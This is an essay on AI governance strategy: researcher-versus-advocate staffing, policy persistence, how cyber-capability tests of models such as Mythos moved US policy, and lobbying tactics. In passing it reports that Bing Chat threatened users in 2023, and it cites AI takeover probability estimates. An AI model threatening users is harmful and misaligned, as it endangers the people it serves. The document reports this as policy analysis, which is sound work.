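The risk figure is even less certain. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has estimated the probability that AI systems take over under several levels of effort. "Plan D" is roughly the present world, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. "Plan A" is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2026) reports that Greenblatt first put the probability at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, and later raised the Plan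 A figure to about 19%. That one expert's revision cut the estimated benefit of Plan A by almost a third, from 38 percentage points to 26. A reporting duty also falls far short of Plan A, so its share of those 26 points would be another guess.

Some choices don't depend on getting this number right. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Jason Green-Lowe (2025) valued a life at $1 million, which makes a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths worth $1 trillion. He put the yearly cost of a strict federal safety law at about $1 billion for the industry and $60 million for the government. Even if the chance were a thousand times smaller, the benefit would roughly cover a year's costs. That margin helps in deciding whether the law is worth having, but not in choosing between a lobbyist and a researcher who would both work on it, because the same risk figure multiplies the value of each. To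 choose between them, the organisation needs to estimate only the factors that differ between them.

### How long a law lasts

There is better evidence on how long policy changes last. Organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to compare good causes by how much they achieve, have typically assumed that passing a policy keeps it in force for about five years more than it would have been otherwise. *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) tested that assumption on American state referendums.

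Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed, using more than 800 votes since 1900 that fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Whether a measure gets 49.5% or 50.5% is largely luck, so the two groups should be alike in other ways, and the outcome of the vote probably explains any later difference between them. Comparing all the measures that passed with all those that failed would be misleading, because a popular policy is more likely both to pass and to survive.

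After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies passed in the first few years or decades after their defeat, but then the gap mostly stopped closing. Freitas-Groff found little sign that people had changed their minds about a policy or that it had built its own support. The best-fitting explanation was that people stop thinking about a subject once the vote is over. The pattern was similar across policy topics, and in smaller samples of ordinary legislation and foreign referendums.

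The gap of about 40 points measures the effect of tipping a vote that was already going to happen. The proposal's backers might have tried again after a defeat, which reduces what a win today adds. Freitas-Groff put the effect at around 60 points for a successful campaign that nobody else would have run, on the fairly strong assumption that winning at the first attempt matters as much in the long run as winning at a later one. A funder's money therefore does more for a neglected proposal than for one with persistent supporters.

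Freitas-Groff estimates that a narrow win gains a policy at least 100 extra years on average, about twenty times the usual assumption. This figure should be adjusted before it is used in the formula for an AI law. If a narrow win raised the chance that a policy was in force by 40-odd percentage points for a century, it would add only 40-odd years, so more than half of the 100 comes from projecting the trend beyond the observed period. Policies that affected many people or had heavy news coverage also persisted less, and AI was heavily covered by late 2026. In Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. In those cases, winning early gains the difference between the strong version and the weak one.

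The larger problem is that a law can remain in force after it stops having any effect. Freitas-Groff points out that policies last so long that technology may make them obsolete before politicians repeal them, and gives transformative AI as a possible reason to use a shorter period. A rule that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power could miss dangerous ones within a few years if developers learn to train them with less. For a federal law on frontier models, five to fifteen useful years seems a more defensible guess than a hundred. Executive orders can end even sooner, as Biden's order on AI did.

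Bad laws also persist. If legislators seldom return to a subject, a flaw in the first version of a law may last for decades, which is a reason to fund careful work before the vote. But Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that later closed, thinks the movement has funded far too much of such work.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe models the expected value of all work on AI governance as something like Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy behind them. This is a condensed version of the earlier formula, in which Q covers how much risk a policy would remove and for how long, and P replaces the chance that it passes. Because Q and P are multiplied, even excellent ideas have almost no expected value when P is close to zero.

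One reason to think P is low is that congressional aides have little time for each proposal. Green-Lowe imagines an aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics, each with 25 competing proposals. Even without interruptions, that leaves one hour a year per proposal. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, though most of them worked largely on other subjects.

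To see how the movement divided its staff, Green-Lowe used the websites and LinkedIn pages of American organisations that favour some kind of AI governance to sort people by job title. The count came to the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one. It left out government employees, most professors, people doing technical alignment research (which tries to make AI systems themselves safer) and the ten staff of Green-Lowe's own group. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1, and allowing for researchers who also do some advocacy lowers it to just under three.

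Green-Lowe did not publish the list, but anyone could repeat the count from public information. Job titles are also only a rough guide to what people do. Still, the ratio would have to be very wrong to reverse the conclusion that researchers outnumbered advocates in 2025. It may well be out of date, because Anthropic later gave $20 million to Public First Action, and a lobbyist hired in December 2026 joins a field with more advocates.

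Green-Lowe calls the ratio backwards. A support worker's value depends on how many people there are to support, so a surveyor is far more useful to a thousand builders than to one. In AI governance, the central task is changing the incentives of AI companies, which only governments and a few others can do directly. Advocates are one step away from that task, people who draft bills are two, people who comment on others' proposals are three, and general theorists are four or more. Green-Lowe would put perhaps 10% or 20% of the field into drafting and similar work, and most of the rest into advocacy.

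The conclusion does not follow from Q × P alone, because multiplication treats the two factors alike and gives no reason to regard one as central and the other as support. The best split depends on how much another person raises each factor. Suppose that quality grows with the square root of the number of researchers, and power with the square root of the number of advocates, so that a team has to quadruple to double its effect. Q × P is then highest when the two teams are the same size. Moving Green-Lowe's 258 people to an even split would raise it by about 22%, which is a worthwhile gain but much smaller than "backwards" implies. For three researchers per advocate to be the best split, quality would have to be about three times as responsive to extra staff as power is.

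A better argument for Green-Lowe's side than the one about the surveyor is that research accumulates. An aide can use a good 2023 paper in 2027, so each new researcher adds to a large existing stock. Most of a lobbyist's work is lost when the aide changes jobs, and somebody has to redo it.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

In a July 2026 essay, Charbel-Raphaël, who runs the think tank CeSIA, argued more broadly that governments and companies already know of many measures that would help and are not applying them. Anthropic received the highest score, 35%, from SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management. A company that adopted every good practice SaferAI found at any company would score 59%. No government had made screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory, though it is a long-advocated and fairly cheap protection against engineered diseases.

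On this account, the cause is that few powerful people have had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Charbel-Raphaël counts 40 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control over AI, and roughly three who push for safety even when it requires some personal sacrifice. The essay proposes at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. It discloses that its author has an interest in this recommendation because CeSIA does that kind of work. Green-Lowe was also raising money for an advocacy group. Both arguments deserve some skepticism, as would a researcher's call for more research.

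Some of the evidence for low awareness depends on how mentions are counted. Charbel-Raphaël searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter who had an AI model read them all found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something like it. Charbel-Raphaël accepted that the search was too narrow, but found only about nine submissions that described the danger as extinction or human disempowerment.

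Events since July also complicate the diagnosis. By mid-September the warnings about rogue agents had reached most of Congress, but no safety bill passed because the Speaker and the president opposed one. By then, the consent of a few people was probably scarcer than general awareness. Charbel-Raphaël's partial answer is that leaders take their views from the advisers, officials and journalists around them, so advocates have to persuade that whole group, which is slow. The essay cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, an unusually effective method, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Charbel-Raphaël concludes that officials need to hear the case repeatedly and from independent people. This also means that an estimate of what one more meeting adds will come out near zero, even if fifty meetings would change a minister's mind.

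Defenders of research reply that many policies would not yet work even if they passed. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) argues that current regulatory proposals urgently need targeted technical research before governments can put them into effect. For example, a law requiring audits removes little risk if no auditor can detect the failure that matters. SaferAI's scores are also consistent with this view, since a company that copied every good practice in the industry would still be 41 points short of full marks. But the scores don't show how much of that gap is due to missing knowledge rather than missing effort.

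One commenter on Charbel-Raphaël's essay worried that AI systems that keep learning after their release might make today's tests useless. Advocates who had persuaded a government to require those tests would then have used their influence on the wrong thing. Charbel-Raphaël answered that people would need mandatory testing and incident reporting to discover that the methods had stopped working, since companies are reluctant to volunteer such data. This is a good defence of reporting duties, but a weaker one of a law that specifies a particular test.

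People also disagree about backlash. Green-Lowe argues that industry will oppose a serious bill no matter when someone introduces it, so an advocate should not count that opposition as a cost of acting now. This is correct for opposition that would arise anyway, because the formula subtracts only the harm that the effort adds. But some harms do depend on the effort. Charbel-Raphaël discusses AI researcher Richard Ngo's view that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can push people into racing or founding new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. In that case, the campaign loses votes and also increases the danger itself.

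The policy writer Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House, fears that early legislation will lock in a bad approach. Charbel-Raphaël traces this disagreement mainly to Ball's low estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the formula supports that explanation. Removing a large risk is worth a good deal of clumsy regulation, but if the risk that a law could remove is tiny, even a modest chance of lock-in can make the whole effort harmful. Two people who agree on every fact about Congress could therefore still disagree about the value of spending more money.

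The practical disagreement is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Charbel-Raphaël still wants research that demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI models, turns general aims into enforceable requirements or finds out which explanations persuade officials. Green-Lowe would keep drafting and polling. Neither objects to technical alignment research, which Green-Lowe expects companies to adopt on their own when it works. They would mostly cut general governance work that advocates are unlikely to use.

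### What changes when politics becomes friendlier

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good AI law would reduce risk by 100 units. It has a 2% chance of passing when politics is hostile and a 30% chance when politics is receptive. One more advocacy team would raise that chance by 0.5 percentage points in hostile politics or 4 points in receptive politics. For the same money, researchers could improve the law so that it would reduce risk by 110 units instead of 100.

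| | Hostile politics | Receptive politics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 2% | 30% |
| Value of one more advocacy team | 100 × 0.5% = 0.5 | 100 × 4% = 4 |
| Value of the research | 10 × 2% = 0.2 | 10 × 30% = 3 |
| Advocacy's value relative to research | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |

Both options gain from the shift, but research gains more, and advocacy's lead shrinks from 2.5 times to 1.3. This follows from Q × P. Raising P by a small amount ΔP adds Q × ΔP, and raising Q by ΔQ adds P × ΔQ. Dividing the first expression by the second gives:

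advocacy's lead = (ΔP ÷ P) ÷ (ΔQ ÷ Q)

The next dollar should go to whichever factor it raises by the larger percentage. In hostile politics, the advocacy team raises a 2% chance by a quarter, while the researchers improve the law by a tenth. In receptive politics, the advocacy team adds 4 points to a 30% chance, an increase of only 13%, so the two options are nearly equal in value.

The value of the research rises fifteenfold, in proportion to the law's chance of passing, while the team's contribution rises only eightfold, so the team's lead narrows. If the team could add 7.5 points in receptive politics, it would keep its lead of 2.5 times. The result therefore depends on a guess about how much the team can add when the law is already more likely to pass. If the law already had a 95% chance, the best advocates could add at most 5 points, and the research would be worth more.

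So far the example assumes that political conditions are the same when the law comes to a vote as when the work is done. But research can be saved for later. If an organisation in a hostile year is confident that politics will be receptive in two years, improving the law now is worth 3, against 0.5 for lobbying now. Even if half of the research is out of date by then, it is worth 1.5. Some advocacy also lasts, such as a friendship with an aide who later runs a committee, and Kingdon's "softening up" depends on advocacy having lasting effects. Still, a group that expects a friendlier Congress has a reason to do research during the bad years that Green-Lowe's staffing argument leaves out.

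Two further complications can reverse the ranking. Raising Q may lower P, because companies often fight the clause that makes a law effective. If an improvement worth 10 units lowers support by 3 points, the law's expected value falls slightly, from 30 to 29.7. Q can also be negative. If a law does 20 units of harm, an advocacy team that adds 4 points of support destroys 0.8 units of value, and the best investment is a researcher who finds the flaw in time. Green-Lowe rules out this case by assuming that almost any AI governance policy would improve on the present situation, which Ball would not accept.

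### Working against the clock

None of this accounts for a deadline, which many people in AI policy think they have. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* (2026), Miles Brundage recalls writing in late 2024 that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, which it did not get. Brundage thinks the best remaining hope is to "80/20" the problem by removing 80% of the risks with 20% of the effort that people would have made if AI had progressed more slowly and serious governance had started earlier.

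In practice, Brundage would concentrate on preventing the worst cases, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon that kills billions or a takeover by AI, and accept that governments will handle some real harms badly, including job losses and AI addiction. Auditing is the clearest example, because there are too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of companies for every kind of risk. Brundage wants them to cover a narrow set of risks at a few dozen companies or fewer. The 70th most capable company might well be dangerous within a year or so, but Brundage is more concerned with whether the seventh is managing its risks properly. Brundage founded AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits, and so has an interest too.

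Triage changes the estimate by accounting for the years in which a law would be useful. A law that takes effect after the catastrophe removes none of the risk. An organisation that expects the greatest danger in 2028 should therefore give little credit to a proposal that could pass only in 2030, and more to a narrow one that could pass in 2027. It should also consider what a quick law would do. Brundage complains that SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, requires them to publish a safety policy but does not require the policy to be good. He also complains that nobody outside a company has to check whether it follows its policy. Passing a law like that counts as a success for P but adds little to Q.

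As Brundage says, the 80/20 figure is a hope. Nobody has shown that a fifth of the effort would remove four-fifths of the risk. Triage also works only if the people doing it know which dangers are the largest, and that is harder to find out in AI safety than in medicine, where a doctor can examine the patients.

A low estimate of a bill's chance of passing can also be partly self-fulfilling. Brundage thought this was true of the belief that "nothing happens in an election year", which dozens of influential people in AI companies and government were repeating early in 2026. Suppose that ten organisations each think a bill has a 2% chance of passing, and each correctly estimates that it could add only half a percentage point by working alone. All ten may decide not to work on the bill, even though a joint effort would have raised its chance to 15%.

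The pessimists correctly forecast that Congress would pass no frontier safety law before the midterms. The outcome alone doesn't show whether their pessimism helped to cause it, since the result would look the same either way. Before the window Leicht expects in 2027, an organisation could estimate the value of extra effort twice, once assuming that its allies join in and once assuming that they don't. If the two estimates differ a lot, contacting those allies is probably the best first step.

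## When does technical evidence change policy?

The estimates so far cover research that improves a law, which someone else then tries to pass. Technical evidence can also change whether officials want to act at all. This seems to have happened in the White House in spring 2026, when tests showed that a new AI model could break into computer networks, and an administration that had opposed oversight began drafting oversight measures.

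Officials use technical evidence for at least three purposes. The first is to learn that a danger exists, for example from a test in which a model hacks a simulated company. The second is to learn whether a rule would work. For the incident-reporting law, that evidence might come from a trial in which ten companies pooled their reports and found faults that none had noticed alone. The third is to give a public reason for action they already want to take, since "our own experts measured this" is easier to defend than a change of mind.

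A single study rarely serves all these purposes. Proof that a model can hack a bank does not show that an audit would have caught the problem. A minister who needs a reason to give the public may prefer a simple demonstration to a better but more complicated study.

### What Mythos showed

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as the Trump administration's "AI and crypto czar", influenced much of its early hostility to AI rules. According to The Week's *AI*, a digest of press commentary, Trump followed Sacks's advice when he revoked Biden's AI policy, lifted export controls on AI chips and threatened to sue states over their AI laws. Sacks lost the post in March 2026.

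On April 7 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws dating back decades, and promised not to release the model to the public. Instead, technology vendors could use it to find and fix flaws under a scheme called Project Glasswing, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported.

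A company's account of its own product is weak evidence, because an alarming claim can also be good advertising. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

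AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access to the network. The simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the test did not show how Mythos would perform against good defences.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a level similar to Mythos in cyber attack tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considered this part of a trend in which hacking ability emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Once another company had a model with similar abilities, Anthropic could not contain the danger just by withholding Mythos.

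### From a test to an executive order

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the most visibly alarmed official. In April he and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell briefed Wall Street chief executives on what Mythos could do, according to AP reporting summarised in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Why Trump Killed the AI Executive Order*. Bessent also thought the White House's top cybersecurity official was moving too slowly, which led to the turf clash described in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026).

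TechCentral.ie reported that other officials, a group of "AI hawks" that included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried mainly about malicious use and about China getting the technology. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models.

Fortune (2026) reported that by early May the administration was considering an executive order to set up a working group on how to evaluate frontier models before release. On May 21 Trump called off the signing of an order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks, by then out of office, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had both lobbied against it.

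Trump signed a narrower version on June 2, without a public ceremony. It directed agencies to design a framework under which companies could show the government their most capable models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that the order called for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The Treasury would run a clearinghouse for cybersecurity threats. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that companies did not have to share anything.

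Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about how much had changed. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the people who wanted to accelerate AI were still in charge. Both descriptions are fair, because the order was a large step for an administration that had wanted no oversight but was weaker than Biden's 2023 order, which had made reporting compulsory.

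Implementing the order was also slow. By September 10 the White House had outlined the framework to a handful of companies but had not published it, and a non-profit was suing to obtain it, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

### How much the evidence explains

Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week, gave three causes for the White House's change of course. Mythos had frightened national security officials, other countries had begun writing their own AI rules, and Sacks's departure had removed one of Silicon Valley's channels to Trump. Foreign rules are the least convincing cause, because the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and the administration spent the following year attacking such rules.

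The effects of Mythos and Sacks's departure are harder to separate because the two came only weeks apart. The content of the order suggests that Mythos mattered. Sacks's departure might have made the White House more open to regulation in general, but it would not explain why the order concentrated on cybersecurity or gave the Treasury a leading role. The departure probably mattered too, since the order might never have reached a signing date if Sacks had still worked at the White House. But even after leaving, Sacks had enough influence to help stop the order in May.

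The evidence does much less to explain why the order was so weak. When officials cut the access period from 90 days to a month, the danger looked no smaller than before. If anything, it looked larger, because a second company now had a comparable model. But Trump had heard from people who opposed the order. The tests probably explain why the White House acted that spring and started with hacking, while opponents' access to Trump better explains why it asked for so little.

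Mythos also seems to have mattered less than the order of events suggests. GPT-5.5 was so close behind that officials would probably have faced the same problem within a few months anyway. Anthropic's announcement and AISI's test may have given the government valuable time to prepare, but that is a smaller effect than causing the policy change.

### How much proof should come first?

Long before Mythos, researchers disagreed about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt any "highly committal policy" to address it. They wanted researchers to work out how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology, and to prepare a blueprint of policies for different conditions. That year Governor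 Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and similarly said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Laws tend to last even when they are mistaken, which supports this caution.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied that the right standard of proof depends on the kind of rule. What they call *substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while *process* rules govern how developers go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance about a danger can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce the missing information.

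Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, although other researchers could have learned from one. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since the documents may turn up in court. Waiting for better evidence without requiring anyone to record it could therefore take a very long time.

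The paper also points out that the article did not disclose that five of Bommasani's co-authors had ties to AI companies. A general note later added to the article says that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make the argument for a high standard of proof wrong.

The two sides are closer on disclosure than this exchange suggests. Bommasani's group also called for testing, incident reporting, a registry of models and monitoring after release. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this, and complain mainly that the article gave regulators no particular role in these measures. Their own 15 proposals include registration, independent risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the gap further by supporting third-party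 evaluation, whistleblower protection and a government system for reporting incidents. Advocates can therefore propose an incident-reporting law to both camps.

Governments had yet to adopt many such rules. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the European Union had nine of the 15 measures fully in place and five partly in place, while the United States had one, its testing institute.

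The Mythos episode supports the case for disclosure rules. Officials learned what the model could do because Anthropic chose to announce it and let AISI test it, and a company with different priorities could have kept quiet. The episode also shows that Casper and colleagues are too optimistic about the burden of process rules, which they consider generally light and, in the case of registration, "practically negligible". The order that Trump abandoned in May dealt with testing models and banned nothing, and TechCentral.ie describes it as voluntary, but Zuckerberg and Sacks still opposed it. A process rule that could delay a launch, or lead to stricter rules later, can attract as much opposition as a mild ban.

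### What Brazilian mayors did with research

Both camps assume that officials will use good evidence once they have it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the best experimental test of this assumption, run in Brazil with a non-partisan association of municipalities. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors at the association's 2016 convention and invited them to a 45-minute session. There, a local presenter explained studies showing that reminder letters increase the number of people who pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters.

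Among municipalities that received no invitation, 32% were sending them. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, or about a third. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation by itself raised the probability by roughly four points. This is still a large effect for a short talk, and larger than the half a point that one more person giving briefings added in the invented example of the reporting law.

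A separate experiment studied officials' beliefs about programmes for young children. The 764 participants could give up lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to see the result of a study, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They moved their beliefs towards the result, and further when the study was large. About a quarter did not change their minds at all, but on average the researchers found little sign that people dismissed results they disliked.

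The tax research was unusually easy to act on. Reminder letters are cheap, a mayor can order them without winning a vote in a legislature, and no industry loses money from them. The mayors also heard about the letters from an organisation they trusted. Hjort and colleagues say it remains an open question whether information would influence expensive or difficult policies as much. A summary of the study, *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices?* (2021), adds that mayors may face many people with an agenda, each supplying selective evidence.

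A federal law on frontier developers has none of these advantages, so 10 points is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate for such a law. The result applies more readily to measures that nobody opposes, such as a state agency's rules for buying software or a small budget for a testing laboratory.

The mayors also learned from randomised trials that a particular policy worked, which is not the kind of evidence AI safety researchers usually offer. Officials learned of a danger from Mythos but still had to argue about the remedy, and Sacks and Zuckerberg could intervene in that argument. Advocates have hardly any comparable trials of AI audits or incident reporting to show a minister.

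### Are safety experts still heard as neutral?

The Brazilian association had the mayors' trust, but Leicht argued in 2025 that AI safety experts had lost that kind of standing with governments. In 2023, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were grateful for briefings, so the experts who gave them could add their own policy ideas. Leicht's main example is the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly, then founded the institute and hosted the Bletchley summit. Two years later, politicians believed they understood AI. Their aides could also find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, and many Republicans associated safety with Biden.

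Much of what happened in 2026 fits this account. The warning about Mythos came from Bessent, Powell and national security officials, rather than from the advocates who had been giving similar warnings for years. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an alert about AI and hacking that said, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Few politicians would dismiss a warning from that source as lobbying.

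But Leicht underestimated how much a test result could influence policy. Leicht discusses accidents and misuse as the events that might change the politics, and warns that the first accident could be catastrophic. The White House began to shift its position in spring 2026 because of what a model, Mythos, had done in controlled conditions. Mythos may also have restored some of the humility officials had in 2023, since they again faced something they knew they didn't understand.

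Leicht's claim therefore holds better for people who recommend policies than for measurements that a government can check. AISI's mission is to inform governments, and its report on Mythos ended with advice to install security updates and control who has access to systems. Not arguing for regulation of developers helps AISI stay credible with politicians of different parties, but it leaves that argument to somebody else, probably somebody less neutral.

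AISI's independence is also limited in practice because it relies on companies to grant it access. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, described it as the only government agency that Anthropic trusted with Mythos. A company that can choose who tests its models can also refuse testing altogether. Mandatory access for testers would remove that choice, and both camps in the dispute over evidence have reason to support it.

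Experts who are not neutral can still persuade people by agreeing with their opponents. Dean Ball, who advised Trump's White House, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's, wrote a joint article in The New York Times calling for mandatory independent audits of developers' safety claims. Ball's support is particularly informative because he is wary of early legislation.

A reader of Leicht's essay compared the situation to the debate over nuclear testing in the 1950s and early 1960s. Some scientists wanted a test ban, equally qualified scientists such as the physicist Edward Teller opposed one, and the public came to doubt that either side was objective. Although the scientists who wanted a ban had lost much of their standing as neutral experts, they got part of what they wanted in 1963, when the Senate approved a treaty banning all but underground tests.

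### What to show a hostile or a receptive government

AISI published a much stronger result on December 1, 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended.

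This is the most useful kind of evidence for a government that is hostile to AI regulation. It concerns banks, companies and foreign hackers, which such a government already worries about, and a break-in that cost $168 is easier to grasp than a probability of AI takeover. Officials can also act on it without conceding that their opponents were right about "AI safety", because they can call the policy cybersecurity, much as Trump's June order did. Officials who don't want audits would have little immediate use for evidence that audits work.

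Once officials want to act, evidence about which measures work is more useful than further evidence of the danger. By December the White House had asked for outside audits, and its task force's minimum standards were due at the end of January. Another demonstration of hacking would add little to what the task force already accepted. The task force would gain more from knowing which checks find real faults, and Zero Energy does not show which do. The test turned the models' safeguards off, so it did not measure how well they hold, and it had no active defenders, so it did not show which defences would stop an attack. AISI could run the same models on the same network with safeguards and defenders in place. Because the network already exists, AISI might have some results before the deadline, whereas a new network could take another five months.

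Reports of real attacks can also help officials choose between rules. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This evidence supports requiring organisations to fix known flaws, which would help whichever model attackers use, more than it supports government restrictions on the models themselves.

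Evidence of danger also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At that rate, models tested in April can complete tasks only about a third as long as December's models can. An advocate waiting out a hostile government should be wary of stockpiling demonstrations. A trial showing which audit methods catch a dangerous model would probably stay useful longer, although new kinds of model could make it obsolete too. A permanent testing team can repeat its measurements when a government becomes willing to listen, which is a good reason to keep paying for one while nobody acts on its results.

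## Should advocates persuade insiders or build public pressure?

A government that refuses to listen won't use a testing team's results, so someone has to make officials want them. Advocates can try to do this by persuading officials directly or by building public pressure.

Persuasion works best on an official who has never heard the argument, or has only heard it put badly. An advocate can explain the danger, answer objections and hand over a draft bill before opponents notice. Persuasion fails if the official already understands the danger and has other reasons to refuse, or agrees and does nothing. Pressure can move such officials because it makes refusing politically riskier. But advocates can't control what the public demands, and a loud campaign gives opponents a reason to organise.

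### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group in London, takes the inside route by asking lawmakers for binding rules against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Alfour (2026) recalls in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that many policy experts advised against this approach. They considered the subject too far outside the Overton window, the range of views a politician can hold without looking extreme, and some recommended talking about current harms instead.

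Alfour, who devised the campaign, thinks most politicians had never heard the argument, and that those experts wrongly assumed politicians knew it and needed careful persuading. The campaign therefore starts by getting attention, through advertisements for the public and cold emails to politicians. It then explains what superintelligence is, why it might be fatal and what preventing it would take. Finally, it asks lawmakers to commit to supporting the campaign.

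ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 had backed its campaign about extinction by February 2026. This is good evidence against the experts' warning that politicians would not tolerate talk of extinction.

This support is much weaker evidence that a law will follow. Lawmakers who answer a cold email are probably more open to the subject than those who delete it, so the next 150 may be harder to persuade. Even if all 112 sit at Westminster, they make up fewer than one in ten members of its two houses. Backbenchers also risk little by supporting a campaign. Ministers control most of the House of Commons' timetable, and a bill they oppose seldom becomes law. In Baumgartner and colleagues' study of lobbying, the allies associated with winning were senior officials, so persuading one minister might help ControlAI more than gaining another fifty supporters.

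### Would a mass movement help?

Leicht argued against recruiting the wider public in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), whose subtitle warned that the field could not control what it started. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, reports the objections in more detail. Leicht thinks safety advocates have two valuable assets, credible experts and a public that vaguely favours regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. To attract supporters, the movement would also have to campaign for popular causes, such as a halt to data centres or a child safety law, and might drop catastrophic risk.

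Transformer itself takes the other side. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. When protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 to demand an end to the AI race, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies would shape what it passed. On this view, people who worry about extinction need the numbers that other causes can bring. (A later section considers what such alliances cost.)

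Both sides can cite the Seismic poll. If people rank extinction last among their concerns, advocates probably can't draw large protests over it, but they should also expect people who protest over another issue to forget about extinction.

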